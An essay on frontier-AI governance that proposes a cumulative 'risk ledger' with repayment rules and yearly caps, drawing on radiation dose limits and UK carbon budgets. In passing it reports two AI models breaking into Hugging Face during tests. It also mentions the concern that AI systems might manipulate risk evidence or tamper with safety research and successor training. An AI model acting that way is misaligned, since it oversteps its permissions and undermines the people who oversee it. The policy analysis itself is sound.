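If every disclosed incident reduced a developer's allowance, the developer would also have a reason to test and disclose less, and the ledger would soon have fewer incidents to record. Anthropic, for example, found and published the filter gap itself. One remedy would be to book a larger debit when an outsider finds a problem that the developer should have found or reported. Another would be to give the re-estimators direct access to the developer's logs.

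### Who makes the second estimate?

If a developer re-estimated its own risk, it would decide whether to debit itself. Anthropic's present arrangement is similar, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic requires an outside review only when a report both covers models able to automate AI research and leaves out so much that the public cannot judge it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review, but had not done so for the August report.

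An outside reviewer can find weaknesses in the evidence behind a company's risk rating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section of the February report on models that automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR accepted the rating largely because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, and a re-estimate would use later evidence in the same way. METR also used material that Anthropic had agreed to share, but a re-estimator with the power to impose debits could not depend on a company's consent.

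A public agency could demand the material, but it would need enough staff to check it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. That might be enough to check a few estimates each year, but hardly enough to rebuild every developer's risk model.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an outside agency build several AI forecasting models and give them read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each model would independently forecast the probability of particular disasters over the next 1 to 12 months, and high forecasts would trigger regulation. A ledger could use the same models for both of its estimates.

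Abaluck's forecasters would run on frontier models, so they might share the faults they are looking for. Anthropic warns that AI systems might manipulate the evidence once they do much of the research behind risk assessments. For its August report, the company tried a similar approach to Abaluck's and had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal messages, documents and code. The instance took 24 minutes and called the section candid, but found one part more reassuring than the full record supported. This was useful, but Anthropic chose the reviewer and the questions.

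The best arrangement seems to be an independent agency that has legal access to the developers and uses AI forecasters as one source among several. It should use the same method for both estimates. If it changes the method, it should redo the first estimate with the new one and record the effect of the change separately. Otherwise a new model of risk could produce a debit when the developer had done nothing differently, much as revised GDP figures lowered the Swiss ceiling for 2025.

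### Should a developer be able to save unused allowance?

Suppose a developer is allowed 10 units of risk a year and uses 5 in each of the first three years. If it can save the rest, its limit in the fourth year is 25. If it uses all 25, the four-year total is 40, which seems to be within the budget. But if the agency later finds that the first three years carried a risk of 8 units each, the developer had saved only 6 units and has already used 15 units of savings.

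Under the Swiss rule, a credit can offset later overruns but cannot raise later spending limits. Even this may be too generous for a risk ledger, since a credit of 15 would offset three debits of 4 with no consequence.

Letting all unused allowance lapse would be simplest, but a developer just under its limit would then gain nothing in the ledger from being more careful. A reasonable compromise is a small credit, perhaps half a year's limit, that offsets only later estimation errors and expires after two or three years. The agency would confirm the credit only after enough time had passed to find hidden problems.

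### One ledger for each developer, or one for all?

The public cares about the total risk from all developers. If five companies each had a limit of 10 units a year, the total could reach 50 units a year, or about 5 percent over ten years. To keep the ten-year risk to 1 percent, the five would have to share 10 units a year, or 2 each.

With a single ledger for the industry, one company's excess would lower every company's limit. If one of five companies exceeded its share by 4 and all five limits fell equally, each limit would fall by 0.8, so the four that stayed within their shares would bear 3.2 of the 4. With separate ledgers, the company responsible would bear all of it, and if its normal limit were 2, its limit would be zero for two years. Separate ledgers under a common total therefore give better incentives, but somebody has to divide the total and keep a share for new companies.

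A ledger would also require decisions about who caused what. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed happened on other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company asking every outside group that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. In such cases, a ledger could charge the developer, because the developer chooses the testers, or split the charge between the developer and the testers.

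Some risks arise only when systems interact, and adding up separate estimates can miss them. *The Irreversibility Budget* uses value-at-risk, a measure from finance for a loss that is rarely exceeded, and notes that a group's value-at-risk can be higher than the sum of its members' individual values. Part of the common total should probably stay unallocated to cover any excess.

A company could keep a ledger voluntarily, but it would have little reason to obey the ledger while its competitors kept none. Anthropic gave up an earlier promise to bring its own models' risk down to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research.

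### What a lower limit would mean in practice

A developer cannot cut risk by 2 units the way a ministry cuts spending by CHF 2 million. It has to change its plans until the estimate falls. Suppose its plans for next year carry 10 units of risk:

- 4 from the public release of a new model
- 3 from AI agents working inside the company
- 2 from the possible theft of its models
- 1 from older products

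If the limit falls to 8, the company could offer the new model only to customers it has checked, which might halve the 4. Releasing the model in July instead of January would also halve it, if the risk is proportional to the time in use. But that would not reduce the risk from theft or internal use, because the model would already exist. To reduce those risks, the company would have to delay training.

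Developers already make choices of this kind. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, while the public gets Claude Fable 5, the same model with stricter filters. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release a more powerful internal model, but was not slowing development broadly. Keeping a model inside the company removes the risk of public misuse, but several of the eight routes to disaster in Anthropic's misalignment analysis begin inside the company, such as an AI tampering with safety research or with the training of its successors.

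### Who could enforce the limits?

Inside companies, the people who want to release a product are usually the ones with the power to stop it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives, and urges the company to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic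 about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

With these powers, the Commission could keep a model off the European market if its developer ignored a lower limit. But it has no such limit to enforce, because the Code of Practice leaves the acceptable level of risk to each developer. It may also learn of incidents late. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, that the EU found out from a company blog post. A ledger would need a legal duty to report such incidents to the re-estimators within days.

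In the United States, the incidents have at least added to the political pressure. The sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

A single government could enforce its part of a ledger by controlling who sells AI in its territory, but it would have much less influence over training and internal use abroad. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. They argue that no company or country can slow down alone. A common yearly total would also need international agreement, and each country would have to allow inspectors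 into its own companies.

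## Can an overrun of risk be repaid?

A developer can offset an overrun of risk in the ledger by taking less risk in later years, which can bring the total back within the risk budget. These later reductions cannot undo the extra danger, because the year of the overrun has already ended, with or without a catastrophe. The Confederation, by contrast, can fully repay an overspend of one franc, since its debt stays a franc higher only until it spends a franc less.

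### The arithmetic of repayment

Let $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$ be the probabilities of catastrophe in each of $n$ years, each assuming that none has happened before. The combined risk is

$$P = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

Each bracket is the chance of getting through one year safely, so their product is the chance of getting through all of them.

A risk budget of 1 percent over ten years, or about 0.1 percent a year, requires a 99 percent chance of getting through the whole period. Suppose analysts put the first year's risk at 0.3 percent. The other nine years must then average

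$$1-\left(\frac{0.99}{0.997}\right)^{1/9} \approx 0.00078$$

or 0.078 percent, which is 22 percent below the normal limit. If the developer went back to 0.1 percent a year instead, the ten-year total would be about 1.2 percent.

| Risk in the first year | Average allowed in the other nine |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.078% |
| 0.5% | 0.056% |
| 0.9% | 0.011% |
| 1.0% | 0 |

An overrun late in the period may be impossible to repay. If the developer uses its normal limit of 0.1 percent a year for eight years and the risk in the ninth turns out to be 0.3 percent, the total is 1.1 percent. Even stopping all development in the tenth year would not bring it back to 1 percent.

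Imagine 100,000 planets like ours. If all of them keep to the plan, about 100 are lost in the first year and 900 in the next nine. If they all overrun in the first year and then repay, 300 are lost in the first year and 700 in the next nine. The total is the same, but the 200 planets that repayment saves are different from the 200 extra ones lost in the first year. The planets as a group are also worse off, because 200 of the catastrophes happen about five years earlier on average than they would have under the plan.

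### The sunk-risk objection

Once the first year has passed safely, its risk is gone. People at the start of the second year face a risk of 0.7 percent over the next nine years if the developer repays and 0.9 percent if it returns to the normal limit. The developer could have provided the extra safety from repaying without any overrun. If that safety was not worth providing before, it is hard to see why an overrun that hurt nobody should make it worth providing now.

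Economists make the same point about sunk costs, which are money already spent that cannot be recovered. Suppose $B(p)$ is the benefit of a year's AI development at risk $p$, and $L$ is the loss in a catastrophe. A planner who weighs the two would choose the risk at which a small increase adds as much benefit as expected harm. That condition, $B'(p) = L$, does not include last year's risk.

The objection also applies to credits. Carrying a risk of only 0.02 percent last year does not make a developer's risks this year any more acceptable. Anyone who rejects repayment on these grounds should also refuse to let developers save unused allowance.

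One answer is that the budget may be a promise rather than the result of weighing risks against benefits. If the public agreed to bear a 1 percent risk over ten years, a developer that imposes 1.2 percent has broken the agreement, even if nothing went wrong. Repayment then restores the agreed total. But it is odd compensation, because people who have come through the first year safely have less risk ahead of them than when they agreed to the budget. They might prefer the benefits of continued development to a repayment they no longer need.

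### Repayment as a deterrent

Repayment makes more sense as a deterrent. A developer that expects an overrun to lower its later limits has less reason to take the extra risk or submit an optimistic estimate. The prospect of lower limits can deter overruns even if imposing them isn't worthwhile in itself, just as a fine can deter speeding without making the past journey safer.

One-for-one repayment is a weak deterrent for a developer in a hurry. In the example, the developer takes 0.2 percentage points of extra risk now and gives up about 0.022 points in each of the next nine years. Suppose a point of allowance is worth the same to it in every year, but it discounts future gains by 20 percent a year. What it gives up is then worth only 45 percent of what it gained. If it had to repay twice the excess, the figure would be about 90 percent. If it stopped completely for two years, the fastest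 possible repayment, the figure would be 76 percent. A developer would care even less about later limits if it expected the first company to reach some capability to win the whole market.

A fine is quicker to collect, but a lower limit has the advantage that a company can't pay to avoid it. A company that expects to earn far more by being first may simply pay the fine.

Regulators may also lack the will to carry out the threat. After a safe year, the sunk-risk objection becomes the developer's best argument for leniency, and a regulator who looks only at future costs and benefits would have to accept it. The Swiss Parliament doubled the repayment period after the pandemic, even though it owed real money. A regulator would have a weaker case for insisting on repayment of past risk.

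### When the error is still there

An upward re-estimate also suggests that current estimates are too low. Suppose that after the first year's revision, analysts think there is a 60 percent chance that their method understates risk by a factor of three and a 40 percent chance that it is accurate. Plans that the method puts at 0.1 percent then carry an average risk of

$$0.4 \times 0.1\% + 0.6 \times 0.3\% = 0.22\%$$

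To get back to 0.1 percent, the developer has to change its plans until the method gives about 0.045 percent. This 55 percent cut is far more than repayment would require.

Greenhouse gas statistics show how an error can affect both past and present figures. The British government's *Final statement for the third carbon budget* (2024) explains that land use went from being counted as a net absorber of greenhouse gases to a net source after estimates of peatland emissions were updated. This changed the figures for every year from 1990 to the latest.

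But correcting an estimate is different from repaying a debt. The limit stays at 0.1 percent, and the developer would have to make the same correction even if its ledger showed no debit. *CENTRY* works on this principle, since it requires a system's current risk to stay within the budget and has no term for past excesses.

If the agency corrects the estimates and also lowers the limit to 0.078 percent, the developer has to bring the method's figure down to about 0.035 percent. Only deterrence or the promise to the public can justify lowering the limit. The case for correcting the estimates is also weaker if the overrun came from a single fault that the developer has repaired, such as a filter that someone had switched off. The old estimate was wrong in that case, but the new one may be right, apart from the chance of similar faults.

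### Risks that outlast the year

Some of the first year's risk may persist into later years. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy, remove its safeguards and run it for years. The developer cannot recall the copies. The same is true of a stolen model, and the developer may not know who has it or even that it was stolen.

Suppose released weights account for 0.05 percentage points of the first year's 0.3 percent, and for the same amount in every later year. They then use up half of each normal yearly limit before the developer does anything new. After repayment, new activity could add only about 0.028 percent a year. The release uses about half of the whole ten-year budget.

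Supporters of the sunk-risk objection can accept this, because persistent risk lies in the future and belongs in any forward-looking estimate. But it affects how the ledger should record a release. If the agency debits 0.05 points each year, a release looks low-risk in the year the developer decides on it. Debiting all 0.5 points at once shows the developer the full risk while it can still change its mind.

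The full charge is partly a guess. If defences improve and the risk falls by 20 percent a year, the ten-year total is only about 0.22 points. The total could exceed 0.5 points if others build more capable tools around the old model. The agency could therefore set aside the full amount at release and adjust it each year, much as the Confederation sets money aside for withholding tax refunds. It should not charge the same risk again in the yearly estimates.

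### Why the account needs a hard cap

If the catastrophe happens, nobody is left to repay the overrun. A developer that had to respect only the ten-year limit of 1 percent could take a 0.9 percent risk in the first year and promise 0.011 percent in each of the other nine. About nine tenths of the risk would then come before the first repayment, and the developer would have to keep its promise only if the first year had passed without a catastrophe.

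The cumulative account therefore also needs a yearly hard cap, which no credit or promise of later restraint should raise. *The Irreversibility Budget* uses a similar test in its simulations of AI agents that make purchases. A run fails if exposure that no authority approved exceeds the $250,000 tolerance in any time window, and low exposure in a later window does not cancel the failure.

In those simulations, routine demand typically fills about 85 percent of the budget. A shared market signal then makes every agent more likely to propose a purchase at the same time. AI developers could face the same problem, because one company's release may push all its rivals to hurry. A cap that leaves no room for such a rush is likely to come under pressure when it is most needed.

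The cap can prevent only the risks that someone recognises in advance. If analysts estimate a year's risk at 0.1 percent and later find that it was 0.3 percent, it is too late to prevent the excess. Planned risk should therefore stay well below the cap, with a margin based on how much analysts have had to revise earlier estimates.

### Radiation limits

Radiation protection already combines a cumulative account with a yearly cap. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is an independent body whose recommendations underlie virtually all national rules. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives its limit for workers as an average of 20 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv. The Health Physics Society explains that the average comes from a judgement that about 1,000 mSv is tolerable over a working life.

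Great Britain's *Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017* normally allow a worker 20 mSv per calendar year. An employer can instead use the five-year account, which allows 100 mSv in any five consecutive years and no more than 50 mSv in any one. It must first consult the affected workers and a radiation adviser, and notify the regulator at least 28 days ahead. The regulator can require the ordinary limit unless it is satisfied that this would be impracticable. Switzerland's *Radiological Protection Ordinance* (2017) has a similar exception, which needs official approval.

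A worker who receives 50 mSv in the first year of a five-year period can receive only another 50 mSv over the remaining four, an average of 12.5 mSv a year. The employer has to offset this planned excess in full with lower doses in those years.

British law, by contrast, returns a worker to the normal rate after an unplanned overexposure, without requiring them to make up for the excess. Under *Dose limitation for overexposed employees*, the worker's limit for the rest of the period is a proportional share of the normal limit. A worker on the yearly limit of 20 mSv who receives 30 mSv by the end of March may therefore receive another 15 mSv over the remaining three quarters of the year, for a total of 45 mSv.

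The official guidance, *Work with ionising radiation* (2018), instead requires the employer to carry out a detailed investigation within three months of the discovery, to establish the cause and prevent a recurrence. The worker can continue only under medical surveillance, and a doctor must help set the revised limit. Germany leaves more to the regulator, which can forbid activities or withdraw licences after an excess, according to BfS's *Limit values for occupationally exposed persons*. Germany also has a lifetime limit of 400 mSv.

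A risk ledger could use the distinction between planned and accidental excesses. A developer that asks to exceed its normal limit would repay in full, while an honest mistake would lead to an investigation and corrected estimates. Developers would then have a reason to present every overrun as an honest mistake, but a debit for negligence would reduce that incentive.

The comparison is less helpful on the sunk-risk objection. A past dose can still cause cancer decades later, whereas a safely completed year of AI development leaves only its persistent risks. Radiation protection also assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, so the next millisievert is no more dangerous for a worker who has already received 50 than for a new colleague. The five-year limit mainly keeps one person from bearing too much of the risk, since the employer can give the work to someone else. A global catastrophe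 would expose everyone at once, so there is nobody to whom the risk could be transferred.

The radiation limits are still a starting point for a cap. The radiation maximum is 2.5 times the yearly average, and the same ratio would cap AI risk at 0.25 percent in any one year. If analysts have sometimes had to triple their first estimates, developers should plan for no more than about 0.083 percent, so that a tripled estimate stays within the cap. The 0.3 percent year in the example would have broken the cap, even though the other nine years could have offset it in the ledger.

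Radiation rules also show why the choice of period matters. If five-year periods are fixed, a worker could receive nothing for three years, then 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two of the next. The worker would receive 200 mSv in four years without exceeding the 100 mSv limit for either period. A rule covering any five consecutive years would limit the same worker to 100 mSv. An AI budget that reset every ten years would have the same weakness, and a developer that overran in the tenth year would never have to repay.

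Unused allowance expires under the five-year rule, but it accumulated under an American table from 1975, reproduced in OSHA's *Maximum Permissible Dose Equivalent for Occupational Exposure*. The table set a lifetime limit of 5 rem (50 mSv) for every year of age above 18. Someone who started radiation work at 40 would have had an allowance of 1,100 mSv, although yearly limits restricted how fast they could use it.

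### Carbon budgets

The United Kingdom keeps a cumulative account of its greenhouse gas emissions. The *Climate Change Act 2008* sets five-year budgets for them. If emissions exceed a budget, the responsible minister can borrow up to 1 percent of the next one, which then shrinks by the amount borrowed, but the minister can carry forward all of any surplus. Both decisions require advice from the independent Climate Change Committee and must be made within 17 months of the end of the budget period.

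The table shows the budgets and surpluses listed in *Carbon Budgets*, with the most the minister could borrow from the next budget:

| Million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Budget | Surplus | Borrowing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 3,018 | 36 | 27.8 |
| 2013–2017 | 2,782 | 384 | 25.4 |
| 2018–2022 | 2,544 | 391 | 19.5 |
| 2023–2027 | 1,950 | – | 17.3 |
| 2028–2032 | 1,725 | – | 9.7 |
| 2033–2037 | 965 | – | 5.4 |

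If an excess is too large to cover by borrowing, the government has missed its budget. It must then explain why and give Parliament proposals for compensating in later periods, according to the official notes on the *Climate Change Act 2008*. No government has had to do this. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) finds the country well on track to meet the fourth budget too, so the British duty to compensate remains untested, like the Swiss repayment rule.

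The disputes have been about surpluses. In 2019 the government carried 88 million tonnes of surplus from the second budget into the third against the committee's advice, but later said it would not use that surplus. The third budget's surplus was much larger. Carbon Brief's *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses surplus* reported that carrying it all forward would have enlarged the fourth budget by a fifth and let emissions rise by around 15 percent.

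The Climate Change Committee's *Future emissions targets must not be loosened* (2024) attributes most of that surplus to outside causes, notably the pandemic and a European Union decision on its emissions cap. Forster's *Advice on the Third Carbon Budget carry-over* added that the committee had assumed no surplus would carry over when it recommended the later budgets. The minister, Claire Coutinho, decided not to carry any forward. A risk ledger that let developers save allowance would be open to the same objection, because a low-risk year could result more from a delayed product or a weak market than from better safeguards.

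Repayment works better for carbon emissions than for catastrophic AI risk. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so emitting a tonne less in 2030 offsets most of the lasting effect of an extra tonne in 2025. Officials can also estimate emissions accurately enough to enforce a 1 percent borrowing limit. The same limit on an AI risk budget of 0.5 percent over five years would let a developer borrow 0.005 percentage points, one-fortieth of the overrun in the example.

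Even a workable repayment rule deters overruns only while people expect it to survive. In October 2025, Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch announced that her party would repeal the Climate Change Act if it won a majority at the next general election (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). A developer facing ten years of lower limits could likewise hope that a new government would abolish them before the developer had repaid much of its overrun.
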